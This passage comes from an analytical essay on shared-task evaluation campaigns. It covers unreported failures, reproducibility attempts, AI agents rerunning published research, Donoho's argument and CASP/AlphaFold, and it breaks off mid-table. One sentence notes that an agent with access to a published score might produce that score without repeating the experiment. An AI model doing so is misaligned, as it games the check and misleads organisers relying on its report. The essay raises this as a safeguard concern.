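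Participants can also change the direction of a campaign. The organisers of MediaEval's video search and linking task revised it every year, using comments from participants and crowdworkers. Eskevich and colleagues describe each version as a compromise that often contained questions they could not yet answer. The organisers started with freely licensed internet videos, which showed that the task was feasible, and then moved to BBC programmes. The BBC material made the task more realistic but also more dependent on an outside partner and on changes in the data's legal status.

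Revising a task in this way keeps researchers from spending years on a badly chosen measure, but it makes scores from different years even harder to compare. Established tasks usually keep the same measure and only add data. Frequent changes therefore make most sense while organisers are still working out what the problem is.

### Choosing tasks that general-purpose models have not solved

Organisers now also have to consider how long a task will remain difficult. One set of ARC Prize puzzles went from hard to largely solved within a year. A CLEF lab takes about a year from its first announcement to its conference, so a company may release a model that solves the task before the runs are due. The results would then mostly show which teams had access to that model.

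Some recent tasks deal with problems that language models create. Examples are TREC's 2025 tracks on retrieval-augmented generation and on choosing between language models. The ARC Prize Foundation instead added a harder test made up of games without instructions, but scores on it soon rose steeply too.

Low scores from current systems are therefore a poor reason to choose a task. NIST asks proposers what they expect to learn, which is a better test. Organisers can still learn from a task that every system solves, for example how little it costs to solve it with a small model or whether automatic judges agree with human ones.

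AI companies also influence which problems researchers choose, because they decide which benchmark results to highlight when they release a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* concludes that the highlighted benchmarks work less as standard measurements than as flexible stories that help companies position their products. Researchers who want those companies' attention have a reason to build tests that suit such stories. An independent campaign can set a less marketable problem if enough teams still want to enter.

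Critics disagree about what should replace the current system. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* calls for a single, continuously updated testing framework with quality control. Such a framework could reduce errors and cheating, but whoever ran it would have even more power over what researchers work on than the twelve institutions in Koch and colleagues' study.

*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) instead argues that researchers should judge an idea through experiments designed for it, partly because rankings often depend on an arbitrary choice of test set. Such experiments can explain more than a leaderboard, but teams that design their own can again pick the setting that suits their method. Organisers could keep the common test and ask each team for a second run with its main new idea switched off. The difference between the two runs would show how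 much the idea contributed, even if the full system came tenth.

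## Why failed approaches are seldom reported

Suppose a team removes its main new idea from its system and the score stays the same. The team knows that the idea didn't help, and other teams could save time if they knew it too. But the team has little to gain from reporting this, and its paper will probably describe something else.

### Twelve attempts at the same dead end

Suppose twelve teams enter a task every year, and each has a one-in-four chance of trying the same approach, which doesn't work. On average, three teams will try it each year, or twelve attempts in four years. If the first three teams report their failure, and everyone reads and believes the report, the other nine attempts won't happen. At 40 hours per attempt, half the development time of a typical entry in the medical imaging survey, a report that might take a day to write would save 360 hours.

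If nobody reports that an approach failed, each team that tried it thinks it was the only one to fail. Parra Escartín and colleagues called this "hidden redundancy" in 2017.

Silence can also make a useless method look good. Suppose that each team tests the approach in a way that wrongly signals an improvement 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of twelve attempts appears to succeed is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46.

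If only that team publishes, the literature contains one success and no failures, and later teams have a reason to try the method again.

In 2023, the BabyLM Challenge asked teams to train language models on at most 100 million words, which is more than most children have heard by the age of 13. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 of the 31 entries used curriculum learning, which presents easier material before harder material. These attempts were largely unsuccessful, though a few brought modest improvements.

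The organisers stated this prominently, but many teams tried curriculum learning again the next year. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that it again produced no high scores. A report would therefore prevent nine attempts at best, and four or five if half the teams ignored it. The teams that ignored the first BabyLM report may have had good reasons. Some earlier attempts had helped a little, and the new rules let teams choose their own training texts, so a different curriculum might have worked.

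### Teams that withdraw

A team whose system does badly in practice may never submit, so nobody outside the team sees the failure. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a contest for AI agents that help run industrial equipment. Of 149 registered teams, 24 got a valid score and 11 appeared in the final ranking. Nobody knows how many of the others tried an idea that failed, and many probably never started.

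Better evidence comes from the E2E NLG Challenge of 2017, in which programs turned a list of facts about a restaurant into a description. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018) explain in *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* that teams in the lower half could withdraw or become anonymous after seeing their automatic scores. Of the 17 institutions that entered, two company groups withdrew and one other group asked for anonymity. The final comparison covers only 14 groups, so the anonymous one seems to be missing as well.

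About a third of the submissions came from industry. If companies also made up about a third of the institutions, there were five or six company groups, two of which withdrew. Company teams in the sample of Nissim and colleagues published descriptions slightly more often than other teams, but this is less impressive given that such a count leaves out companies that withdraw.

Parra Escartín and colleagues describe the E2E rule as a step towards encouraging teams to report negative results. Anonymity can encourage this if the score and the method stay public, but withdrawal removes both.

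The E2E results also show what a field can lose when teams withdraw because of a low automatic score. That score compared the wording of each description with descriptions written by people. A plain neural network from Sheffield came 19th of 21 systems by this measure. Human judges rated its sentences the most natural, but put it in the lowest group for overall quality. Similar networks with an extra step that checked the content did well on quality, which helped to show what the plain network lacked. A system built from handwritten templates came 14th on the automatic scores and second on quality. Readers would have missed both results if the teams had withdrawn, as they probably could have.

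In 2017, Parra Escartín and colleagues suggested that organisers could report only the top half of the ranking, so that teams would not fear a low place. This would probably keep some teams in the contest, but it would hide most of the evidence about what doesn't work. It would be better to publish every score and method and let low-ranked teams stay anonymous. But few teams may want this, because an anonymous team gets no credit for its paper.

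### Results without a paper

About 9% of the teams in Nissim and colleagues' sample published no description of their system. The share is higher in some recent tasks, including those on detecting whether a text supports or opposes something (*StanceEval 2026*, 2026), translating Arabic dialects (*AlexandriaX 2026*, 2026), identifying hazards in food recall notices (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, *SemEval-2025 Task 9*, 2025) and polarisation (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, *SemEval-2026 Task 9*, 2026).

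| Task | Entries in the final test | Entries with a paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StanceEval | 30 teams | 20 |
| AlexandriaX | 13 teams | 12 |
| Polarisation, first subtask | 79 teams | 56 |
| Food hazards | 99 submissions | 27 |

A paper can be missing for reasons other than a failed method. The StanceEval organisers excluded some entries for breaking the rules, and some participants in the food task opened several accounts to get around its limit of one submission. Even so, in two of these tasks roughly 30% of the teams did not explain what they had done.

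Randl and colleagues include only teams with a paper in their official results, as do Naseem and colleagues. *SemEval-2025 Task 1* (2025), on idioms, *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), on emotions, and *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), on sentiment, follow the same rule. The rule gives teams a reason to write, but it also lets a team with an embarrassing score avoid the ranking by not writing a paper. It also makes missing papers harder to count, because every ranked team has a paper. Randl and colleagues partly offset these problems by keeping a full unofficial ranking on the task's website, which preserves the low scores but not the reasons for them.

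Organisers can avoid the problem by asking for the explanation earlier. The Fragile Families Challenge, a contest on predicting how the lives of disadvantaged American children would turn out, required everyone to upload their code and a written explanation with their predictions. According to *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (2018), the organisers did this partly to discourage misuse of the data. The requirement also meant that teams had to explain their methods whatever their final rank. But it adds work for every participant, and a team in a hurry may write only a few lines.

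### What papers and overviews leave out

A team that does write a paper usually describes its final system. In the medical imaging survey, a typical team used roughly nine tenths of its computing on versions it discarded. In the first subtask on polarisation, participants made 5,764 practice submissions and only 267 in the final test. Most discarded versions probably had bugs or slightly different settings, but some must have tested ideas that failed.

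In the 2017 survey of language-processing researchers, 70% of respondents leaned towards reporting positive results over negative ones. Respondents were describing their own habits, so the survey doesn't measure how many failures stay unpublished. Some said that negative results make a paper harder to publish. In comments on a related question, many said that only the best systems need full descriptions, and two complained about tight page limits, such as four pages.

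Doctoral students have a particular reason to hide failures because they need publications at leading conferences. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of work, including its failures, mentions the student who writes up a different result after an experiment fails. The problem is subtler for senior researchers, who tend to remember their past work as more coherent than it was.

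The organisers' overview could fill some of these gaps, but it usually concentrates on the winners. Randl and colleagues describe the top three systems in each subtask and include a section called "What Worked Well", but none on what didn't. They do compare the average scores of different designs and conclude that handling both subtasks together did not generally help. Naseem and colleagues discuss two leading systems in the first subtask at length, then briefly mention that systems built for a single language mostly did poorly.

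Organisers can also report failures without any team having to admit to them, because they hold every team's output. Randl and colleagues gave each text in their training and test data a difficulty score, from 0 if every submission classified it correctly to 1 if none did. Several texts scored 1. Later researchers can start with those texts and check whether they are hard to classify or lack the necessary information.

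### Are shared tasks a good place for negative results?

Nissim and colleagues argue that shared tasks are an ideal place to report negative results, because a team can publish a paper without a high score. Some respondents to the 2017 survey agreed. One said that researchers learn from shared tasks which techniques fail, and that teams with poor results can publish findings that other venues would probably reject.

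In the first subtask of the food task, 8 of the 27 ranked teams scored below the organisers' best baseline, and in the second, 7 of 26 did. All of them had written papers, although an ordinary conference would be unlikely to accept many papers on methods that lose to a standard baseline. The official tables also show that the winner of the first subtask came 21st in the second, below the baseline. The second BabyLM overview states in its summary that no entry in the track combining text and images beat the baselines.

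There is less evidence that researchers act on such information. Rowe and colleagues interviewed a representative of a fairly large search company who had avoided several unpromising lines of research thanks to TREC's workshops and papers. Academics also told the team that, without TREC, they would have wasted time repeating other people's unsuccessful work. These interviewees were recalling the benefits of a campaign they had used and mostly valued, and nobody counted the projects they dropped.

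Rowe and colleagues also mention that some of this unsuccessful work had never been published. Participants therefore seem to have learned about some failures by talking to each other at the workshop. This helps attendees, but researchers who only read the proceedings may repeat the same mistakes.

On balance, Nissim and colleagues are right that shared tasks are a better place for negative results than most conferences, but so far this applies mainly to whole systems. A low score in a public ranking shows that a system did badly, but not which part caused the poor result. The ideas that teams tried and dropped mostly go unreported, in shared tasks as elsewhere.

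### Bad ideas and bad implementations

A failed experiment can mean that the idea is wrong or that the team implemented it badly. The team that won the first food subtask tried training one model to recognise both the hazard and the product, which worked slightly worse than training separate models. But the team also compensated differently for rare categories in the two set-ups, so either change could explain the result. Another leading team linked the two subtasks in one system and found that this helped.

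A simple calculation shows how much a single failure should count. Suppose that an idea has an even chance of being good. A team that tries a good idea makes a mistake 40% of the time and sees no improvement, while a bad idea never brings an improvement. After one failed attempt, the probability that the idea is good is

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29.

Researchers would be wrong to abandon the idea at this point if a success would be valuable. After three independent failures, the probability falls to 0.4³ / (0.4³ + 1) ≈ 0.06. In the earlier example, failure reports from all three of the first year's teams are therefore much more useful than a report from only one. The three failures count for less if the teams all used the same faulty starting kit.

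A useful report helps readers tell the two explanations apart. It should include an ablation, in which the team removes or adds one component, leaves everything else unchanged and measures the difference in score. It should also give a margin of error for that difference. Suppose a system gets the same score on 1,000 questions with and without the new component, but the two versions differ on 40 of the questions. The standard error for this paired comparison is 0.63 points, so the component could still raise or lower the score by about 1.2 points. The team can say that it found no large effect, but it hasn't shown that the component is useless.

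An error analysis sorts the wrong answers by type. It can show, for example, that a method fails on long texts but works on short ones. Access to the code lets other people look for mistakes. Nissim and colleagues make the same point, and they propose a public track in which teams would share everything they use, including code.

Organisers have adopted parts of this proposal. The 2013 CoNLL task had already limited outside data and tools to publicly available ones, and the food task required participants to share their code. Neither rule required teams to release their own new data or trained models, as the public track would.

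Nissim and colleagues also suggest an online form with a separate section on what did not work. The organisers of the 2025 task on idioms sent teams a short questionnaire about their approach, and the second BabyLM Challenge had a standard form for details such as a model's settings. Both mainly record the submitted system. A question about what the team tried and dropped would take participants a few minutes to answer, and the organisers could summarise the answers in the overview, making it easy to see when several teams had independently dropped the same approach.

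The 2021 checklist by Parra Escartín and colleagues includes questions about whether low-ranked teams can write a shorter paper and whether organisers encourage an error analysis. Offering a shorter paper is sensible when a team would otherwise write nothing, provided there is still room for an ablation study.

### Journals, workshops and records for AI agents

Researchers have also set up places to publish failures. The *Journal of Interesting Negative Results*, for language processing and machine translation, began in 2008, but Parra Escartín and colleagues found that it had attracted little attention. In 2020, researchers held the first Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!".

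These venues suit failures with a general lesson. They are probably less useful for stopping teams from repeating a failed approach to a particular task, because new entrants will read the last overview and the winners' papers before they search a general journal. Entrants would be more likely to see a list of failed approaches on the task's own website.

AI agents could make such lists easier to produce and use. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, Wang (2026) tested a shared store of failures for research agents. One agent turns each failed attempt into a short record in a fixed format. Before its next experiment, a second agent must explicitly accept or reject each record, so it can ignore failures that don't apply to its own problem. Wang tested this on repeated attempts at scientific programming tasks and on two problems in mathematical physics. Agents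 with the store did better than agents without it and used less text. On the physics problems, they solved new tasks that none of the others could. Records from one problem also helped with a different one.

The agents in this experiment had no reputation to protect, and they read everything in the store. Human teams in a contest have a reason to keep their failures secret, since knowing about them would save a rival time. Organisers could collect the records along with the final runs and publish them only after the ranking. This could produce a lot of material. The NVIDIA entrant who won a Kaggle contest with the help of language models left about 700 experiments out of the winning entry, all of which could have gone into such a store.

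## Whether shared data makes research repeatable and faster

People who call a result reproducible can mean four different things. Take the search system in the rail strikes example, which scored 0.6 when a keyword search scored 0.4. Another researcher could:

- rescore the stored run, by counting the relevant documents in the saved list again;
- rerun the software, by giving the same program the same documents and query and checking that it returns the same list;
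- rebuild the method, by writing a new program from the description in the paper;
- test the finding on new data, by checking whether the method also beats keyword search on other documents and topics.

With shared data alone, researchers can only rescore old results. TREC publishes its runs and judgments, so anyone can compute an old score again. To rerun a system, a researcher also needs the program, its settings, the software it depends on and any extra data it used. Rebuilding a system requires a description without important gaps. Testing the method on new data requires a second collection, which somebody has to pay for, but it comes closest to showing whether the method works in general.

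*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is often unclear which meaning of “reproducible” a paper is using. In *Overview of the NTCIR-14 CENTRE Task* (Sakai, Ferro and colleagues, 2019), a result is “replicable” if another group gets it on the same data and “reproducible” if the group gets it on different data. *A Shared Task of a New, Collaborative Type to foster Reproducibility* (Branco, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses the two words almost the other way round.

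### What shared data leave out

In the 2017 survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, 64% of respondents said they saw a lack of replicability in some shared tasks. Respondents needed only one bad experience to say yes, but many also commented that teams reveal too little about their systems for others to repeat the work. Because of a fault in the form, only 89 people answered the next question, and 81 of them considered a lack of replicability a problem.

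Hopfgartner and colleagues go further and attribute a "complete lack of reproducibility" to shared tasks that collect only output. That claim is too strong for the scores, which anyone can recompute, but fair for the systems, because the organisers never had them. Hopfgartner and colleagues also cite the retrieval researcher Norbert Fuhr, who argues that methods have become too complex for a paper to describe every component and setting.

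Even simple methods have this problem. *Overview of the 2019 Open-Source IR Replicability Challenge (OSIRRC 2019)* (Clancy, Ferro and colleagues, 2019) lists the scores of several search programs on the 2004 Robust collection. Four used BM25, the standard keyword formula, and their average precision was 0.234, 0.236, 0.243 and 0.253. The lowest and highest differ by 0.019, not much less than the 0.024 that the neural model DRMM gained over its BM25 baseline. The programs probably differ in their default settings and in how they process words, and they may have used different parts of each topic. If a paper reports only that BM25 was used, the missing details can therefore hide a publishable improvement or be mistaken for one.

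### Asking teams for their code

In 2015, TREC invited participants to submit "open runs", each backed by a public repository containing the code that produced it. Voorhees, Rajput and Soboroff (2016), in *Promoting Repeatability Through Open Runs*, report that slightly under a quarter of the 87 teams did so, submitting 79 runs from 19 repositories. The researchers then tried to recreate the runs with about as much effort as an ordinary user would make, but could not recreate any of them.

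Most of the obstacles were mundane. Nine repositories had missing or incomplete instructions, and five contained code that would not compile. Four were empty or had an invalid address, and one held only the organisers' own code. Another contained a program that compiled but needed proprietary data. The programmers could probably have fixed many of these faults quickly, but TREC did not check the repositories when teams submitted them. Voorhees and colleagues suspect that some teams meant to add their code after the deadline and never did.

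Some runs would have been impossible to recreate even with perfect code. In one track, systems monitored Twitter live, so the same program would find different tweets the next day. Voorhees and colleagues suggest recording the stream and replaying it.

OSIRRC, a workshop at the 2019 SIGIR conference, had much better results. Participants put their search programs into containers, which bundle a program with the software it depends on. They helped the organisers design a control program, the jig, which starts indexing and search in each container and then scores the output. Thirteen teams submitted 17 containers. The organisers ran them all from scratch on a rented cloud machine and obtained 80 runs on three TREC collections.

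OSIRRC probably did better because everyone worked to one format and the organisers ran the software themselves. The systems were also easier to package, since many were established search engines that already had users. Only two of the containers used neural ranking models, and the jig did not yet support graphics processors. OSIRRC also accepted programs without their source code, so a researcher may be able to rerun a system without finding out how it works.

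### Rebuilding other people's systems

The organisers of CLEF, NTCIR and TREC started a joint series called CENTRE, in which teams rebuilt successful systems from earlier campaigns. The NTCIR edition measured success by the improvement over a baseline:

effect ratio = average improvement in the new experiment / average improvement in the original.

A ratio of 1 means the improvement is as large as before, and a ratio of 0 or less means it has disappeared. In the rail strikes example, the original improvement is 0.2. If a rebuilt system scored 0.5 and a rebuilt keyword search scored 0.4, the effect ratio would be 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

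Only one team, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, entered the NTCIR edition. It had to work from the published papers, without the original code. In its first experiment, it rebuilt two systems and tested them on the original data. The better system still led on average, by 0.051 on the main measure (nDCG@10) compared with 0.081 originally, an effect ratio of 0.63. But its leads on individual topics were at best weakly related to the original ones, with a correlation of 0.15 that was not statistically significant.

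The team also tested two systems from TREC 2013 on the NTCIR collection, and this time the effect ratio was 0.78. The team's runs had not contributed to the pool for that collection, so Sakai and colleagues had assessors judge another 2,553 documents for all of them. The ratio then rose to 1.06, so incomplete judgments had made a successful test look only partly successful.

In the CLEF editions, 17 teams enrolled in 2018 and 19 in 2019, but only one submitted anything each year. According to *CENTRE@CLEF2019* (Ferro, Fuhr and colleagues, 2019), the 2018 team reported that resources used in the original paper were no longer available. The 2019 team, from the Technical University of Applied Sciences in Cologne, rebuilt two runs trained on old judgments for the same topics. For one run, the team could produce results for only 33 of the 50 topics, because the original paper did not explain how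 to handle a topic missing from one of the two training collections. The original authors explained this by email. The team couldn't attempt the other target runs because they required a dataset it would have had to buy.

REPROLANG, a 2020 language-processing task, attracted more teams. Its organisers chose 11 papers whose authors had agreed to be the target of a reproduction. They received 18 submissions, rejected seven for formal faults such as missing software, and published the other 11, which covered seven of the target papers. They also ran every team's software. To check that a program had not stored the expected answers, they removed part of the test data and saw whether the output changed. Branco and colleagues describe this as a heavy burden in staff time and computing. One program failed until they found a machine with more graphics memory.

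Branco and colleagues found that the target papers generally presented no special problems, but authors who expect trouble are unlikely to volunteer. One of the volunteers, Sowmya Vajjala, was less satisfied. Four teams had reproduced a paper by Vajjala and Taraka Rama on grading learners' language skills from their essays. Vajjala (2020), in *REPROLANG 2020 Language Proficiency Scoring Task*, had expected this to be easy because the code, data and results were all public. Many of the scores came out close to the originals, but small differences, such as which version of a common accuracy measure a team calculated, changed some of the conclusions. Three of the teams also tried the method on further languages, and all three reached different conclusions there, so the original finding did not hold in general.

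### When people do the scoring

Even rescoring is safe only if the judgments are stored. Many language-processing papers instead report ratings that people gave to a system's output, and new raters may disagree with the old ones. ReproNLP, a shared task that began under another name in 2021, repeats such ratings. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report mixed results:

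| What people rated | Pairs of systems that kept their order |
| --- | --- |
| Informativeness of summaries | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions and answers | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning | 6 of 15 |
| Errors in scientific definitions (both raters agree) | 1 of 3 |

In the third experiment, the system that originally came first, with 90 points out of 100, came last with 46. In a fifth experiment, which compared only two systems, one laboratory confirmed the original order and another reversed it. Belz and colleagues point out that a disagreement doesn't show which study was at fault, since either group of raters may have been unusual. If organisers publish the individual ratings, others can check the arithmetic, but testing whether the ranking depends on who did the rating requires new raters.

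### Why so few teams entered

Participation depended heavily on what a team could gain.

| Attempt | What teams did | What came in | What teams could gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC open runs, 2015 | Published their own code | 19 repositories, none usable | A label on the run |
| OSIRRC, 2019 | Packaged search programs, mostly their own | 17 containers from 13 teams | Others can use the program as a baseline |
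| CENTRE at CLEF, 2018 and 2019 | Rebuilt others' systems | 1 team each year | Mainly a workshop paper |
| REPROLANG, 2020 | Rebuilt others' systems | 18 submissions, 11 accepted | A paper at the main conference |
| ReproNLP, 2025 | Repeated human ratings | 8 studies | Part of a joint research project |

The other two CENTRE editions also had one team each, not counting a second team at TREC that missed the deadline. About 6% of the teams that registered for CENTRE at CLEF submitted anything, compared with 29% for the image tasks at ImageCLEF 2025. All eight ReproNLP studies came from laboratories in the organisers' own project, although outsiders could also have entered.

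A team that enters an ordinary shared task can win, or at least publish a method of its own. In a reproduction task, the best it can do is match another group's score. If the scores differ, the team can't easily tell whether the original authors or its own members made the mistake, and it may have to suggest in public that a colleague was wrong. The work can also be harder, because the team has to fill gaps in the other group's description of its method and sometimes buy data.

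Most of the benefit of rebuilding a method goes to other groups. Suppose that a rebuild takes 160 hours and has a one-in-four chance of revealing that the method doesn't work. If 20 other groups would each have spent 40 hours on that method, the expected saving is 0.25 × 20 × 40 = 200 hours. The rebuild is worthwhile for the field, which saves an expected 40 hours overall, but the team that does it loses 160 hours.

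REPROLANG partly solved this problem by offering a conference paper, which researchers need anyway. But four of its 11 accepted papers dealt with the same target, and four targets attracted nobody, so organisers can't count on participants to check the papers that most need it. Sakai and colleagues proposed making CENTRE part of a larger NTCIR search task, where teams would already have the data and the software. That would make taking part easier but wouldn't solve the lack of credit.

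Organisers can get reruns more easily by requiring everyone who enters an ordinary task to submit working software. Campaigns that run participants' programs next to sensitive data already get this software as a by-product. A team has more reason to package its own system than to rebuild a rival's, and organisers can find faults while the team still remembers the code. Attitudes also seem to be improving. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) found that the views and experience of researchers in language processing and machine learning are moving towards better practice.

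### AI agents that repeat published work

AI agents could change these incentives, because they do tedious work without needing a publication. They first became good at rerunning published code. CORE-Bench, which Princeton University researchers released in 2024, gives an agent a published paper's code and data, along with questions it can answer only by running the code. At its release, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached 95% after the researchers had corrected the grading, and they declared the benchmark solved. The papers all came with code that was known to run, so this doesn't show that an agent could have made up for the code missing from TREC's empty repositories.

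Rebuilding a study without the original code is harder. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), agents had to do this for 20 machine learning papers, and graders checked thousands of requirements. The best agent tested at release met about 21% of them. On three of the papers, doctoral students reached 41% in 48 hours, while the best agent reached 27%. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so their scores from that test are a lower limit on what they can do now.

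Organisers could use such agents to test every submission and report missing files to the team before the deadline. They could also have an agent rebuild each system from its paper alone, which would expose gaps like the one the Cologne team found. But an agent can't recover a lost dataset. Organisers would also need a check like REPROLANG's, because an agent with access to the published score might produce it without repeating the experiment.

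### Donoho's explanation of fast progress

Researchers who can easily repeat each other's work should also be able to build on it faster. David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford University, makes this case in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). The argument has four premises:

1. If researchers share their data and code and compete on an agreed measure, anyone can rerun the best method and try to improve it with very little effort. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility".
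2. When this takes little effort, good ideas spread quickly and improvements build on each other.
3. Machine learning has adopted all three practices, while most other fields have adopted one or two.
4. Machine learning has recently progressed much faster than most fields.

Donoho concludes that the three practices explain the speed, and that other fields would also speed up if they adopted them.

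The fourth premise is hardly in doubt, and the history of search research gives the second some support. TREC supplied shared data and comparable scores from 1992, but working code was scarce, and for a decade the published improvements on its older collections did not accumulate. Donoho would expect this of a field with only two of the three practices. However, researchers could also publish gains over weak baselines, which gave them a bad incentive that shared code would not have removed.

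The third premise is only partly true. Rerunning a model is easy in the best-organised parts of machine learning, but not throughout the field. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, for example, could reproduce fewer than half of the neural recommendation methods they examined.

The conclusion is the weakest part, because computing power and money grew at the same time. Speech researchers had competed on common data since 1987, long before the rapid progress of the 2010s. That progress began when graphics processors made large neural networks practical, but free code-sharing sites and toolkits also spread in those years, so we can't tell from the timing whether hardware or sharing explains it.

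Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the contribution of computing power more directly in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, but that growth in computing contributed more to the improvement. Sharing and competition can directly explain only the part that came from better methods. They may have helped indirectly with the rest, since rising scores on public tests gave companies a reason to buy more computers.

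Recent progress in AI is also hard to reconcile with Donoho's argument. The leading AI companies no longer publish the code or training data of their best models, yet those models have continued to improve quickly. One possible reply is that each company follows all three practices internally, with staff sharing code and comparing results on the same tests. The companies also started from openly published methods. This reply is plausible, but it implies that fast progress does not require public sharing, at least for an organisation with enough money to be a research community of its own.

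The three practices help researchers find out quickly which ideas work and copy them. How much this speeds up research probably depends on the ideas researchers have and the resources they have to try them.

### Protein structure prediction

CASP, the protein contest, is a good test of this view because its record covers both slow and fast periods. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and participants have to predict the shape from the sequence of the chain. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The scorer lays the predicted structure over the real one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four:

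GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

If the four percentages are 50, 70, 85 and 95, the score is 75. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considers a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory result.

CASP offered shared data and a strict blind test from 1994, and participants met after every round to explain their methods. Progress on the hardest proteins, those without a known relative to model them on, was still slow for many years, and in 2016 the best groups scored only about 40 on them. Proteins differ in difficulty from round to round, so small changes in score mean little, but there was clearly no breakthrough in the first two decades.

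Predictions had begun to improve by then because programs could guess which amino acids touch in the folded protein by comparing many related sequences. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other across related species. Neural networks made these guesses much better. The share of correct guesses by the best program on hard proteins rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. Academic groups did much of this work, and CASP's assessors measured it and made it widely known.

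DeepMind, a Google company, first entered in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, used a neural network to predict the distances between amino acids. Its median score on the hardest proteins was 58.9, and the next group's was 52.5. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior et al., 2020) reports that AlphaFold predicted 24 of the 43 hardest structures with high accuracy, compared with 14 for the next best method. AlphaFold clearly won, but rival groups were using similar ideas.

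In 2020, a redesigned AlphaFold scored 87.0 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. Scores on the hardest proteins had risen from about 40 to 87 in four years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold's typical error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

Much of what made this possible came from outside CASP. DeepMind trained the program on about 170,000 structures from a public archive, which laboratories had filled over half a century at enormous cost. DeepMind also had a large, well-paid team. The final training run used the equivalent of roughly 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks. A rich university could have afforded that, though probably not all the failed versions that came before it.

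Shared code did not produce the breakthrough either, since DeepMind did not release AlphaFold's code until July 2021. In the months after the 2020 contest, a University of Washington group used what DeepMind had said about its method to build its own program, RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy. Once the code was public, other groups could use AlphaFold itself, and most of the leading entries in the 2022 round built on it. This fits Donoho's claim that shared code spreads a good method quickly, but not the larger claim that sharing explains the breakthrough.

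CASP itself contributed a clear target and a trustworthy measurement. For years, its scores showed that the problem was unsolved, which was useful to anyone deciding where to invest. In 2020, biologists trusted the scores because the test structures were unpublished, and within days they were convinced that a company new to the field had largely solved the problem for single proteins.

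## Estimates of the total return: the TREC study and citation counts

A campaign's benefits are hard to weigh against its costs because the costs are mostly in money or working time, while the benefits include better experiments, avoided dead ends and scores that people trust. In the RTI study, Rowe and colleagues tried to express both sides in dollars for TREC from 1991 to 2009. In 2016, a speaker at NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium* still quoted their result as three to five dollars of benefits for every dollar invested. The estimate rests on survey answers about what would have happened without TREC, so its reliability depends on how the team asked the questions.

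### A world without TREC

Rowe and colleagues imagined a world in which nobody had set up TREC or anything like it, and research on search had continued without this support from NIST, DARPA and other public agencies. The benefit of TREC is what researchers would have lost in that world.

The TREC study accepts that another government agency might eventually have started a similar programme. Two British researchers had proposed a large shared collection in 1975 but never got the money, and in the early 1990s nobody was publicly discussing anything like TREC. The assumption that no other agency would have stepped in affects the total benefit much more than the ratio of benefits to costs. If another agency had started an equally good and equally expensive programme in 2000, only the years up to 1999 would count towards TREC's impact, with reported benefits of $35.2 million and costs of $11.0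 million. The undiscounted ratio would fall only from 3.5 to 3.2, but the net benefit would fall from $75 million to $24 million.

Earlier studies of NIST programmes had asked people how much labour and material they saved. This did not work for TREC, because many researchers could not say what they would have done without it. Some said they would have chosen different research, and a few companies might not have existed. The search engine Inktomi, for example, grew out of a formula that a Berkeley researcher had published at TREC. The team therefore used contingent valuation, in which people directly estimate what something is worth to them. Environmental economists use this method to value things that nobody sells, such as clean air.

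### The bidding questions

Of the 404 responses to the online survey, 93 came from people at organisations in the United States, 153 from people elsewhere, and 158 from people who did not give their employer's name or location. Only the 93 American responses count towards the main estimate. Of these, 28 were from people at companies, 61 from universities and four from government or institutional laboratories.

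Respondents had to imagine that a manager or accountant wanted them to justify their organisation's use of TREC. The survey then asked whether TREC had contributed at least Y dollars of value to their research. After a yes, it asked again with a higher amount, and after a no, with a lower one. The amount came from this formula:

Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X.

- M is the membership fee of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data, including some of TREC's.
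- N is the number of full-time staff who work on search research and development.
- R is the share of these staff for whom the respondent can speak.
- V is the cost of one such person for a year. The team took the average weekly pay of a production worker in the software industry ($1,406.98), multiplied it by 52 and doubled it for benefits and overheads, which gives $146,326.
- P is the percentage of staff costs under consideration. It starts at 50%.
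- X is the number of years for which the organisation has used TREC's resources.

Take a firm with ten researchers that has used TREC for ten years, and a respondent who can speak for all of them. With a fee of $200,000, the first question is about

(200,000 + 10 × 1 × 146,326 × 0.5) × 10 ≈ $9.3 million.

The fee of $200,000 for companies comes from the main text of the report. The copy of the survey in the appendix gives $20,000, which would lower the first bid to $7.5 million. The appendix is probably the better guide to what respondents saw. For the same firm, the possible bids are:

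| P | Bid with a fee of $200,000 | Bid with a fee of $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
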